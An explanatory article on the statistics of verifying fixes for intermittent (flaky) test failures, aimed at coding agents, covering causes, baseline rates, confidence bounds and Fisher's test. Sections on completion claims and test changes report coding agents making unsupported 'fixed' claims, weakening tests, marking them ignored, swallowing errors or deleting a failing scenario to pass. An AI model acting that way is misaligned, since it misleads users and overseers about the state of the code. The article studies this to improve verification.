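# How much evidence an agent needs before claiming a nondeterministic bug is fixed

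## Intermittent bugs and why a passing run proves little

A nondeterministic bug, also called an intermittent bug, is a defect that makes the same code fail on some runs and pass on others. Such bugs occur in programs that run several threads at once, read a clock or depend on another machine. Repairs are hard to check because the usual method is to run the program again, and a program that still has the bug often passes. Much of this checking now falls to agents, which are AI systems that edit code, run commands and report the result with little step-by-step direction.

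Suppose a test failed in 6 of 120 runs. An agent edits the code and runs the test once more, the test passes, and the agent reports the bug fixed. But 114 of the earlier runs passed too, so the new run would have had about a 95% chance of passing even if the agent had only edited a comment.

If the test had failed on all 120 runs, a pass after the edit would be strong evidence of a fix, since a useless edit would almost never produce one. With the intermittent failure, the next run would pass after about 95 of every 100 useless edits and after every perfect edit. A single pass therefore raises the odds of a perfect edit over a useless one by a factor of only about 1.05.

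A test is flaky if it both passes and fails on the same version of the code. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Muşlu and colleagues, 2020) cites figures of almost 16% of Google's 4.2 million tests and about 4.6% of the tests in five Microsoft projects. The baseline failure rate, p, is the chance that one run fails before the fix, under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a test that fails on a busy build server may never fail on an idle laptop. In the example, the natural estimate of p is 6/120, or 5%.

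A clean run is a run after the edit in which the failure did not occur. The agent in the example has one clean run, and its statement that the bug is fixed is a completion claim. Users have reason to check such claims. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports.

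### Where the nondeterminism comes from

In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) examined 201 commits that appeared to fix flaky tests in Apache Software Foundation projects, and could classify the cause in 161. The largest group, 74 commits, involved not waiting long enough for an asynchronous call, which starts some work and returns before the work has finished. One test for the database HBase started a server, slept for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. Two seconds was usually enough, but the test failed when thread scheduling or the network delayed the server.

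Another 32 commits dealt with threads interfering with one another. The standard example is a data race, in which two threads use the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing coordinates them. If two threads each add one to a shared counter, both may load the value 7 and store 8, losing one count. Luo and colleagues describe a similar bug in Hive, a data-warehouse system. The code looped over a settings table shared by several threads, and the program threw an exception if another thread changed the table during the loop. Whether that happened depended on the interleaving, the order in which the threads' steps ran.

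Test order accounted for 19 more. In Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets, several tests read a file that another test wrote. The test framework didn't guarantee their order, so a test could try to read the file before it had been written.

Unordered collections can also make a single test pass on one run and fail on the next. *FlakyGuard* (Li, Behrang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a repair tool at Uber, shows a test that expected one exact string, but the production code built that string by looping over a Go map, a data structure whose order can change from run to run. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) reports that tests of SAP's HANA database often expected rows in a fixed order from queries that lacked an ORDER BY clause.

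Another of the Uber tests depended on the clock. The test computed a cutoff from the current time, the code under test computed the same cutoff a moment later, and the test could fail when the two readings fell in different seconds. Randomness can cause very rare failures. Luo and colleagues found a test that failed only when a randomly generated byte was 0, which happens in 1 run in 256 if the byte is evenly distributed. Outside services can cause failures unrelated to the code. A test that contacts a remote server fails when the connection fails, and remote connections caused 60% of the network-related cases in the Apache sample.

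The frequency of each cause depends heavily on the system. Unordered collections account for a third of the 197 FlakyGuard repairs that Uber's developers accepted, but only one of the 161 Apache commits. In 559 reports of fixed flaky tests for SAP HANA, the most common causes were concurrency (23%) and timeouts (16%). An agent therefore can't rely much on general frequencies when guessing the cause of a particular failure.

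### How a failure can stop without a fix

In his textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), Linux kernel developer Paul McKenney lists three things that may have happened when a failure seems to have gone away after an edit. The edit may have made the failure less likely without removing the bug, fixed only one of several related bugs, or had no effect on the failure.

Programmers often lower the probability of failure on purpose. The web framework *next.js* had a test that waited three seconds for an operation to finish, and its developers raised the wait to ten. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021) cites this as a patch that makes the timing problem less likely without directly fixing its root cause, since an overloaded server can still take eleven seconds. According to *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023), adding or lengthening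 a timeout is among the most common repairs for such tests, even though it cannot completely remove the flakiness. Of the 74 Apache repairs for asynchronous waits that Luo and colleagues examined, 42 only made failure less likely, including all 20 that added or lengthened a sleep. The HBase repair was one of the better ones because it replaced the two-second sleep with a call that waits until the server responds.

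An edit not meant as a fix can also lower the failure rate. A "heisenbug" is a bug that changes its symptoms or vanishes when someone tries to track it down. McKenney's example is a shared counter that loses counts. Adding print statements will probably make the losses much rarer or stop them, because printing changes the timing. If an agent adds logging to investigate a race and then sees clean runs, the logging itself may be the reason.

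The HBase test also shows how several related bugs can make the same test fail. It started a second server and slept for another two seconds before checking that one. A developer who fixed only the first sleep would have fixed a real bug, but the test would still have failed whenever the second server was slow.

Edits that have no effect on the failure are also well documented. Lam and colleagues looked at Microsoft tests that developers had declared fixed after increasing a time value in the test. For some of them, repeated runs showed that the new value didn't change how often the test failed. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tried to repair a database with missing tables. It added calls to create the tables and said that the tables would now exist, but its routine discarded every SQL statement it was supposed to execute, because each chunk began with a comment. The user restarted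 the server and saw the same errors. If the errors had appeared on only 5% of restarts, that restart would probably have seemed to confirm the fix.

It is hard to say how often repairs of intermittent bugs fail. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, studied fixes in Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. They found that 39% of the concurrency fixes were incorrect, the highest rate among the common bug types. Luo and colleagues judged that all 32 concurrency repairs they studied had removed the flakiness, but they kept only the latest commit for each test, which excluded earlier failed attempts. Lam and colleagues add that such research has relied on developers' claims that a change was a fix. The 39% figure seems safer to keep in mind after an agent's first attempt.

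One more run barely helps distinguish these possibilities. The table shows them for the test that failed in 6 of 120 runs. The 5% rate comes from those runs, and the other rates are illustrative.

| What the edit did | Failure rate afterwards | Chance that the next run passes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 5% | 95% |
| Lengthened a wait, so that failures became five times rarer | 1% | 99% |
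| Fixed the bug behind five of the six failures | about 0.8% | about 99.2% |
| Removed the only cause | 0% | 100% |
| Skipped the test | none can appear | 100% |

Each clean run lowers the chance that a surviving bug stays hidden, but never to zero, which is why McKenney says absolute certainty would take an infinite amount of testing.

### When the fault, or the edit, is in the test

The last row of the table needs explaining, because changing a test is sometimes the right repair. The two-second sleep in HBase was in the test, and the failure wasn't evidence of a fault in the server. The Hive exception came from the product, and users could have run into it. Both problems showed up the same way, as a test that sometimes failed.

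Faults in the product are common enough that an agent shouldn't assume the test is at fault. Of the 161 Apache commits, 38 changed the code under test as well as the test, and nearly all of these fixed a real bug in that code. The share looks smaller for SAP HANA, where Berndt and colleagues attributed 36 of their 559 reports to defects in the application. However, their method gave each report a single label, so a race inside the database could have been labeled as a concurrency problem instead. In *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), developers said that for one common category of flaky test, 34% of repairs involved examining the production code rather than the test.

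Loosening a test can be legitimate. If a query doesn't guarantee row order, a test that requires one order is wrong and should accept any order. But the same kind of edit can remove the check the test was written to make. One Uber test checked that the code made a particular call, and it failed when it finished before a background task had made the call. A language model given only the test code changed the expectation from "the call happens" to "the call happens at most once". The failures stopped, but the test would now pass even if the code never made the call, which is the bug it was meant to catch. FlakyGuard, which was also given the production code, made the test wait for the background task.

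Other agents have gone further and disabled the check that was failing. Ziftci, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Developers in the Flow*, report that some repairs suggested by FlowAgent, a Google system for fixing failing tests, got a test to pass by marking it to be ignored or by wrapping the check in code that swallowed the error. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that reached a passing result on its seventh retry by silently deleting the scenario that kept failing. More runs won't expose these edits, because a disabled check can't fail. Someone has to read the changes to the test before its passing runs can count as evidence.

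### Four things "fixed" can mean

Even if the edit didn't change the test and the runs are reported honestly, "fixed" can mean four things: the failure has not appeared since the edit, it is less frequent than before, it is rarer than some stated rate, or its cause is gone.

"The failure has not appeared since the attempted fix" describes past runs, so it can be true after a single clean run. The statement is of little use without the number of runs.

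To support the claim that a failure is "less frequent" than the baseline, the agent needs enough clean runs that a test still failing 5% of the time would very probably have failed at least once. "Rarer than a stated rate" instead means rarer than the tolerated failure rate, the highest rate the user would accept after the fix. Someone who runs a test once a night may accept one failure in 200 runs, but at that rate a team that runs it thousands of times a day would see failures every day. A stricter rate requires more runs, and McKenney points out that showing a tenfold improvement takes far more testing than showing some improvement.

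Saying that a bug's cause is gone is a claim about how the program works. The HBase developers could make that claim because they could point to the assumption that the server would answer within two seconds and to the line that no longer relied on it. Clean runs alone can't establish the claim, since a bug with a low enough failure rate produces the same clean runs. An explanation alone can't either, because it can be wrong, as it was for the agent that set out to create the missing tables.

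One of these claims can be true while another is false. A longer sleep can make a failure less frequent without removing its cause. Repairing only one of the two HBase sleeps would have removed a cause, but the test would still have failed occasionally. In the running example, the agent's records support only the weakest claim, that the failure did not appear in the one run since the edit. A user who reads "fixed" will probably assume the cause is gone and stop looking for it.

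## Measuring how often the failure occurred before the fix

Clean runs after an edit are evidence of a fix only to the extent that the unfixed bug would have made some of them fail, which depends on the baseline failure rate, p. Suppose the agent in the running example collects 50 clean runs. An edit that fixed nothing would have about a 36% chance of producing that result if p is 2%, an 8% chance if p is 5%, and a 0.5% chance if p is 10%. To judge how strong its evidence is, the agent therefore has to measure p on the code as it was before the edit.

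The agent therefore needs to measure p on the unfixed code, under the same conditions it will use to test the fix. The machine, load, build settings and number of tests running in parallel should all match, and the test should run alone in both sets of runs or with the rest of its suite in both. If the agent adds logging to investigate, it should use the logging in both sets or in neither, since logging can change the timing.

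A test can stop failing just because the machine is less busy. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (Leal, Silva and Teixeira, 2026) describes a test that sleeps for one second and then checks that a timer measured one second to within 10 milliseconds. It passed all 100 runs on a lightly loaded machine, but failed 6 of 100 when other processes competed for the processor and memory. An agent that measured the failure rate on the busy machine before its edit, then tested the edit on the quiet one, would probably see only passing runs, even if the edit did not fix the bug.

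Parallelism can have a similar effect. For *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025, revised 2026), Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues tested the core library of Qiskit, a toolkit for programming quantum computers. Qiskit's developers told the researchers that their setup used more parallelism than the project's own test servers. The researchers reduced it, reran the tests and saw less flakiness.

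The baseline should also count only failures caused by the bug being fixed. Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, attributed 28% of the flaky tests they found to the test infrastructure, such as packages that sometimes failed to install. If two of the six failures in the running example had been installation errors, the baseline would be 4 in 120. An agent can usually tell infrastructure failures from the bug's own failures by comparing error messages.

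### What 6 failures in 120 runs can establish

The estimate of 5% is uncertain, because a test that really fails on 3% or 8% of runs could easily fail 6 times in 120. If the runs are independent, meaning that their outcomes don't influence one another and they share no hidden condition, the number of failures in n runs follows the binomial distribution:

P(k failures) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

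Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. The Clopper-Pearson interval, also known as the exact binomial interval, uses this formula to find the failure rates that are compatible with the observed count. At 95% confidence, its two limits for 6 failures in 120 runs are:

- **Lower limit, 1.9%:** at this rate, the chance of six or more failures is 2.5%.
- **Upper limit, 10.6%:** at this rate, the chance of six or fewer failures is 2.5%.

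Statistics libraries can compute both limits from the beta distribution. For x failures in n runs, with x between 1 and n − 1, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x). In the example, these are Beta(6, 115) and Beta(7, 114). If the agent repeated the 120-run measurement many times, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

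The next table compares three baselines that all give an estimate of 5%. The last column gives the chance of 50 clean runs if the edit had no effect, first at the lower limit of p and then at the upper limit.

| Failures before the edit | 95% interval for p | Chance of 50 clean runs after a useless edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.13% to 24.9% | 94% to almost 0% |
| 6 in 120 | 1.9% to 10.6% | 39% to 0.4% |
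| 60 in 1,200 | 3.8% to 6.4% | 14% to 4% |

With 1 failure in 20 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is almost 200 times the lower one, so the agent knows little more than that the test can fail and usually passes. The common textbook shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −4.6% to 14.6%, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out high rates that are still plausible.

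With 6 failures in 120 runs, the choice of method matters less. Kim and colleagues use the Wilson interval, an approximation that is more accurate than the textbook shortcut when failures are few. Here it gives 2.3% to 10.5%. With either method, the low end matters more when judging a fix, because a rarer bug is more likely to go unnoticed through a series of clean runs. Ten times as many baseline runs would make the interval about a third as wide.

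### How rare real intermittent failures are

A bug that appears in 5% of runs is fairly easy to measure. Many real ones are much harder, as Lam and colleagues found at Microsoft in 2020. They ran known flaky tests from three projects 500 times each, on machines with the same configuration and on the version of the code where Microsoft's system had detected the flakiness. Only 3 of 7 tests (43%) in the first project, 95 of 545 (17%) in the second and 21 of 85 (25%) in the third both passed and failed at least once. The other tests gave the same result on all 500 runs.

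Among the tests whose results varied, the median failure rate was 0.2% in the first project, 29.4% in the second and 0.6% in the third. The 0.2% is based on only three tests, each of which failed once. The exact confidence interval for one failure in 500 runs is 0.005% to 1.1%.

In 2021, Gruber and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects. They ran each test 200 times in a fixed order and 200 times in random orders. They then used each flaky test's observed pass and failure rates to calculate how many runs would give a 95% chance of seeing both outcomes. If a test fails at rate p, the chance of seeing both outcomes in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n − p^n. A typical flaky test whose failures didn't depend on test order needed 170 runs, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.7%. A typical order-dependent test needed 31 runs in random orders.

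Gruber and colleagues' figure of 170 is the number of runs that would usually expose a typical flaky test from their own collection, though they describe it as the number needed to be 95% sure that a test isn't flaky. A test that fails once in 1,000 runs had only an 18% chance of failing during their 200 fixed-order runs, so most such tests never entered the calculation. Gruber and colleagues estimated that they had found at least 61% of the flaky tests of this kind, but that assumes the ones they missed fail about as often as the ones they found.

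Kim and colleagues ran far more repetitions and did find rarer failures. They ran the test suite of Terra, Qiskit's core library, 10,000 times for each of 23 releases, which took about 70 years of processor time. Of the 62 flaky tests they found, 34 failed at most once per 1,000 runs and 13 failed on more than 10% of runs. The median failure rate was 0.09%. The exact distribution may not carry over to other software, since they suspect that nearly half of the tests failed because of tiny numerical differences. But rare failures also occur outside Qiskit. They cite an earlier dataset of 811 flaky tests from 24 projects, with 10,000 reruns per project, in which 100 reruns would have exposed only about 45% of the tests and 1,000 about 67%.

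Developers usually run a test far fewer times. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), a study of SAP HANA and three other databases, ran each test 30 times, which it describes as similar to SAP's own approach. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of catching a test that fails 15% of the time. The test in the running example would pass all 30 runs about 21% of the time, and a test with the median Terra failure rate would do so about 97% of the time.

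### Why the first estimate is usually too high

People usually start investigating an intermittent bug after the test has failed several times in a short period. Such a cluster is partly bad luck, so the failure rate tends to drop back towards its long-run value afterwards even if nobody changes the code (regression toward the mean).

If a test fails on 2% of runs and a server runs it 120 times a day, it will fail 2.4 times a day on average, but six or more times on about one day in 29. If a developer opens a bug report on one of those days and uses that day's runs as the baseline, the estimate of p will be 5% or higher. The next day will still have 2.4 failures on average, so an agent that had only edited a comment in between would seem to have cut the failures by more than half.

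The Microsoft tests were selected this way. When a test failed, the build system reran it once by default and labeled it flaky if the second run passed. At that point the test had failed one of its last two runs. Yet most of the tests that Lam and colleagues reran gave the same result in all 500 further runs. Regression toward the mean probably explains part of this, though server conditions may also have differed when the original failures occurred.

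Agents can introduce the same bias themselves. An agent may naturally rerun a test until it fails, conclude that the failure is reproducible and start editing. If the test failed on the third run, the agent might estimate the failure rate at one in three. For a bug that fails on 5% of runs, such estimates average about 16%. Someone who relied on that number would expect the bug to reappear far sooner than it would, and would accept too few clean runs as evidence of a fix.

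The agent should choose the number of baseline runs in advance, finish all of them, and leave out the failures that prompted the investigation. In the running example, 6 failures in 120 runs is a fair baseline if the agent had already decided on 120 runs and started counting after it received the bug report. If those 120 runs are the reason someone filed the report, the agent should measure again. It should also measure again when a team picks the test that failed most often that week out of hundreds, because that test is especially likely to have failed more often than usual by chance.

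### When the agent never saw the failure

Sometimes the baseline runs produce no failures even though someone has reported the bug, and recent studies suggest that this is common. Leal and colleagues took 137 tests that Gruber and colleagues had found to be flaky and ran each one 100 times on different hardware. Only 49 (36%) both passed and failed. Another 100 runs of each test under heavy load brought the total to 62 (45%). Of the remaining 75 tests, 61 passed every time.

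Leal and colleagues infer that more runs would have recovered few of those 61. That isn't certain, because a test that failed once in the original 200 fixed-order runs has an estimated failure rate of 0.5%, and at that rate it would pass 100 runs in a row about 61% of the time.

So some of the 61 may fail rarely. Others may fail only under conditions that were missing the second time, since Leal and colleagues ran each test alone, while the original study ran whole suites.

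Java tests show a similar pattern. In *A Dataset of Reproducible Flaky-Test Failures* (2026), Rafi, Sumon and colleagues started from 1,745 flaky tests for which developers had accepted a fix. They could find and compile the right version of the code for 1,473, but couldn't reliably reproduce the failure for 421 of these, even with tools built to provoke particular kinds of flakiness. Bugs that involve several processes can be even harder to reproduce. In *SysPro* (2026), up to two hours of repeated random runs reproduced none of 19 such bugs.

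If the failure never occurred before the edit, the agent should expect not to see it afterwards, whether or not the edit worked. For example, a bug with the median Terra rate of 0.09% would produce 100 clean runs about 91% of the time after a useless edit, so 100 clean runs raise the odds of a perfect edit over a useless one by a factor of only about 1.09. If the failure can't occur at all under the agent's conditions, the factor is exactly 1, however many runs the agent adds. The clean runs are some evidence that the failure is rare under those conditions, but so were the runs before the edit.

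Agents often rely on checks that have this weakness, even for ordinary bugs. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded the checks that a coding agent ran while repairing 110 reported bugs, then ran the same checks on the unfixed code. Of the 2,548 comparable passing checks, 46% also passed on the unfixed code. In 23.8% of the runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a repair and every comparable passing check also passed on the unfixed code. If the bug is intermittent, a check that passes once on the unfixed code may still be useful, because it may fail on a later run. But a check that has never failed on the unfixed code has the same weakness.

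An agent in this position may still get a baseline from the build server's records. If they show 6 failures in 3,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 0.2% under the server's conditions, so the agent should compare it with later runs on the server, not on its own machine. The count should also cover a period that nobody chose because of its failures.

Without such records, the agent can't claim that the failure has become less frequent. It can report that it never reproduced the failure, say how many times it ran the code before and after the edit and under what conditions, and explain which possible cause the edit addresses. A stack trace from the original report that leads to the changed code would support that explanation, but the clean runs provide almost no support for it.

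## How many clean runs are needed

Even if an agent's edit did nothing, the test might pass every time by chance. The number of clean runs the agent needs depends on the baseline failure rate and on how much of this risk the user will accept.

A test that fails with probability p passes a single run with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the chance that it passes n of them in a row is:

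P(no failures in n runs) = (1 − p)^n

At the 5% rate of the running example, a useless edit would still produce 10 clean runs about 60% of the time. To find how many runs bring the chance down to an accepted level α, set (1 − p)^n equal to α and take logarithms:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

The agent has to round the result up to a whole number of runs. People usually describe α = 5% as 95% confidence and α = 1% as 99% confidence. For the running example at 95% confidence, n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4, so the agent needs 59 clean runs.

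| Failure rate before the edit | Clean runs for 95% | Clean runs for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

McKenney derives the same formula and also gets 44 runs for a 10% failure rate. For a 1% rate he gives 458, but if the bug remained, all 458 runs would still pass slightly more than 1% of the time, so the correct figure is 459.

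Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 54% more runs, whatever the failure rate. In the running example, every further 45 clean runs make a useless edit about ten times less likely to pass every run. Rarity increases the number of runs much more, since a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many. At the median rate of 0.09% that Kim and colleagues measured for Qiskit's flaky tests, 95% confidence would take 3,328 clean runs.

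Few projects can do that for every change. Kim and colleagues calculate that even 1,000 reruns have less than a 10% chance of exposing a test that fails once in 10,000 runs. They recommend a small number of reruns for each commit, more in nightly testing, and the most before a release or for tests with a history of flakiness. A test that an agent has just repaired for flakiness belongs in the last group.

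These figures assume that every run was clean. If the original failure comes back even once, its cause is still present, no matter how many runs passed before it.

### The rule of three

The same equation can be solved for the failure rate instead of the number of runs. Given n clean runs, it then gives the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with them at the chosen confidence level. For 95%:

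(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the bound is approximately 3/n. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3. After 300 clean runs, for example, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published reports of keyhole surgery on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the reports included a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, but the upper bound on the risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the report. Similarly, an agent with only a few clean runs can't rule out a substantial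 failure rate.

Eypasch recommends the shortcut for n above 30, but it is already close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact formula gives 14%. For the running example's 59 clean runs, the shortcut gives 5.1% and the exact formula gives 4.95%. For 99% confidence, the shortcut uses 4.6 instead of 3.

An agent that gets its bound from a statistics library may see a higher number, because libraries often return a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Breitung and Maes (2015) point out in *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* that this makes the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide when there are no failures. The lower limit is then zero, and the true rate can't fall below that, so the interval has 97.5% confidence. For 59 clean runs, its upper limit is 6.1%. Both bounds are valid, but the agent should know which one it is quoting.

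The upper bound is also higher than a best estimate of the failure rate. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, warn that 3/n is far too pessimistic as an estimate and propose 1/(2.5n) when there have been no failures. After 59 clean runs, that gives about 0.7%. The usual estimate, failures divided by runs, gives 0%, and 1/(n + 2), which Breitung and Maes favor, gives 1.6%. When the data contain no failures, the estimate depends mostly on the method. The bound is easier to defend, but it doesn't predict that the test will fail 5% of the time.

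### Ruling out the old rate and bounding the new one

The agent can use the same formula to check whether the failure rate fell and whether it is now low enough. It enters the old failure rate for the first check and the tolerated failure rate for the second.

Suppose the user in the running example would accept one failure in 200 runs, or 0.5%. At 95% confidence, ruling out the old 5% rate takes 59 clean runs, but showing that the new rate is below 0.5% takes 598. If each run lasts 30 seconds, the first takes about half an hour and the second about five hours. McKenney gives a similar example of a test that fails 30% of the time. At 99% confidence, showing some improvement takes 13 clean runs, and showing a tenfold improvement takes 152.

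The next table shows why 59 clean runs don't answer the second question. The middle columns give the chance of seeing no failures if the edit did nothing, and if it made the failure five times rarer without removing the cause.

| Clean runs | Chance if the rate is still 5% | Chance if the rate is now 1% | 95% upper bound on the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
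| 30 | 21% | 74% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 55% | 4.95% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 299 | under 0.001% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 598 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

After 59 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is only just below the old rate. An agent that had lengthened a timeout and cut the failure rate to 1% would see 59 clean runs more than half the time. It could fairly say that the failure had probably become less frequent, but not that the bug was fixed, because a user who ran the test 1,000 times a day would still see about ten failures a day.

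The 598-run check, however, rejects many good repairs. If an edit cut the failure rate to 0.1%, a fifth of the user's 0.5% limit, there would still be a 45% chance of at least one failure in 598 runs. Such a failure would show that the bug was still there, but not that the rate was above 0.5%.

Cook, in *First time seeing a rare event*, calculates how the first failure changes the estimated failure rate. With no failures in N runs, the 95% interval is roughly 0 to 3/N. With one failure, it becomes roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N. For one failure in 598 runs, that is about 0.02% to 0.8%, so the agent could no longer claim a rate below 0.5%. If the user only needs the failure to be rare, the agent can plan from the start to allow one failure, but it then needs 947 runs to support the same 0.5% bound. Allowing a failure makes no sense if the user needs the cause to be gone.

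Even a very large number of clean runs can't rule out a small failure rate. Kim and colleagues found no flaky tests in 10,000 runs of Terra release 0.45.2, although the releases just before and after it had 21 and 18. By the rule of three, any given test in that release could still have had a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000.

### Stress tests measured in hours

Some tests don't divide naturally into runs. A stress test may keep a program busy until it crashes or someone stops it, so what matters is how long it ran. The Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a period when they happen independently at a steady average rate, replaces the binomial here. If failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to α gives:

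T = −ln(α) / λ

McKenney's example is a test that fails about three times every ten hours, so λ is 0.3 failures per hour. For 99% confidence, the test has to run for 4.605 / 0.3, or about 15.4 hours, without failing. (McKenney's printed figure of 14.3 hours is an arithmetic slip.) For 95%, ten hours are enough. The rule of three also applies. After T hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T per hour.

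McKenney also tries a shortcut, treating each hour as one run with a 30% chance of failure, and gets 13 hours. This is too low because some hours contain more than one failure, so at 0.3 failures per hour, only 26% of hours contain any. Using 26% in the formula for separate runs gives about 15 hours. He argues that the error is small compared with the usual uncertainty about the failure rate, which is fair, but the shortcut still leads to too little testing.

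Rare failures also require long testing when the evidence is counted in hours instead of runs. McKenney describes a bug in RCU, a mechanism that lets Linux kernel threads read shared data without locking. The bug appeared about once every hundred hours of focused stress testing, so showing at 99% confidence that a fix had reduced its frequency would have taken about 460 hours without a failure, or 19 days on one machine.

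The Poisson distribution can also handle a repair that helps without fully working. In another of McKenney's examples, a test fails about once an hour, and after an edit it fails only twice in 24 hours. If the edit had done nothing, the expected number of failures would be 24, and the chance of two or fewer would be:

e^(−24) × (1 + 24 + 24²/2) ≈ 0.00000001

An agent should report that the edit almost certainly had an effect and that the program still fails. McKenney adds that this result is no excuse for leaving the remaining bugs unfixed.

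### When the baseline is uncertain

So far, the calculations have treated the 5% baseline as exact, although the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2%.

Kim and colleagues therefore use the lower end of the Wilson interval for p instead of the estimate. In the running example, the lower end is 2.3%, which raises the number of clean runs needed for 95% from 59 to 129. The correction is larger for rarer failures. The requirement rises from 299 to 363 for a test that failed 100 times in 10,000 runs, but from about 30,000 to about 169,000 for a test that failed once in 10,000.

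Fisher's exact test compares the two sets of runs directly and doesn't need a value for p. Suppose the agent has 6 failures in 120 runs before the edit and none in 59 runs after it. If the edit made no difference, the six failures could have fallen anywhere among the 179 runs. The chance that all six would fall among the first 120 is:

C(120, 6) / C(179, 6) = 0.087

So a useless edit would produce a split this favorable 8.7% of the time, not the 4.8% the simpler formula gives. Lowering that probability to 5% takes 77 clean runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 136 instead of 90.

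The 0.087 is a one-sided p-value because it counts only results in which the failures came before the edit. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, say that a one-sided value is appropriate when the question is one-sided, as "did the failure become less frequent?" is. They also advise stating that the value is one-sided, because people normally expect two-sided values. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.18, because it also includes results that would suggest the edit made things worse.

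Greenland and colleagues also recommend reporting the p-value itself instead of only whether it falls below 0.05. In the running example, 76 clean runs give 0.0501 and 77 give 0.0486. The extra run brings the p-value below 0.05 but adds almost no evidence.

The next table applies both methods to the three 5% baselines from the previous section.

| Failures before the edit | Clean runs if p is exactly 5% | Using the lower Wilson limit | Using Fisher's exact test |
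|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 336 | 380 |
| 6 in 120 | 59 | 129 | 77 |
| 60 in 1,200 | 59 | 76 | 60 |

With 1 failure in 20 runs, the simple formula is badly misleading. Even the estimate of 336 clean runs is unreliable, because using the exact lower limit raises it to almost 2,400. In this comparison, a hundred extra baseline runs reduce the number of clean runs needed under Fisher's test by about 300. Another thousand baseline runs would reduce it by only 17 more, so an agent that already has 120 should usually use its remaining time to test the edit.

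The two methods differ because Fisher's test measures how surprising the whole set of results would be if the failure rate had stayed the same, while Kim and colleagues' method sets the number of runs high enough to expose the bug even if its true rate is near the bottom of the plausible range. Once the results are in, Fisher's test seems better for judging whether the rate fell. The lower limit of the plausible range is useful for planning, especially when missing the bug would have serious consequences.

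The same problem affects stress tests. If McKenney's rate of 0.3 failures per hour came from just three failures in ten hours, and T clean hours followed, the comparable figure is the chance that all three failures would fall in the first ten of the 10 + T hours. That chance is (10 / (10 + T))^3, which drops to 1% after about 36 clean hours, more than twice the 15 hours needed if the rate were known exactly.

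### What 95% confidence does not mean

59 clean runs don't show that there is a 95% probability that the bug is gone. The calculation shows only that 59 clean runs would be unlikely if the bug were still there at its old rate. Because it assumes the bug is still there, it can't also give the probability that this is true.

If a test fails 5% of the time and an agent edits only a comment, the bug is still there. But if the test then passes 59 times in a row, the formula gives the same 95% confidence as it would after a careful repair. The 95% describes how the procedure performs over many uses. If agents made 1,000 useless edits like this one and required 59 clean runs after each, about 48 of the edits would pass. The probability that a particular edit worked also depends on how likely it was to work before anyone ran the test.

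If a test fails 10% of the time, a useless fix has about a 1% chance of passing 44 runs in a row. McKenney misstates this as a "99% probability that our fix was actually a real improvement". Greenland and colleagues list the corresponding misreading of p-values first among the 25 misinterpretations they discuss. In the running example, the p-value of 0.087 doesn't mean there is an 8.7% chance that the edit did nothing.

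The failure rate could still be above the upper bound. Greenland and colleagues stress that a confidence interval depends on the data and on all the assumptions behind it. A 0.5% bound from 598 clean runs can be wrong if the test machine was less busy than before the edit, if the runs weren't independent, or if the agent left out an earlier batch that contained a failure.

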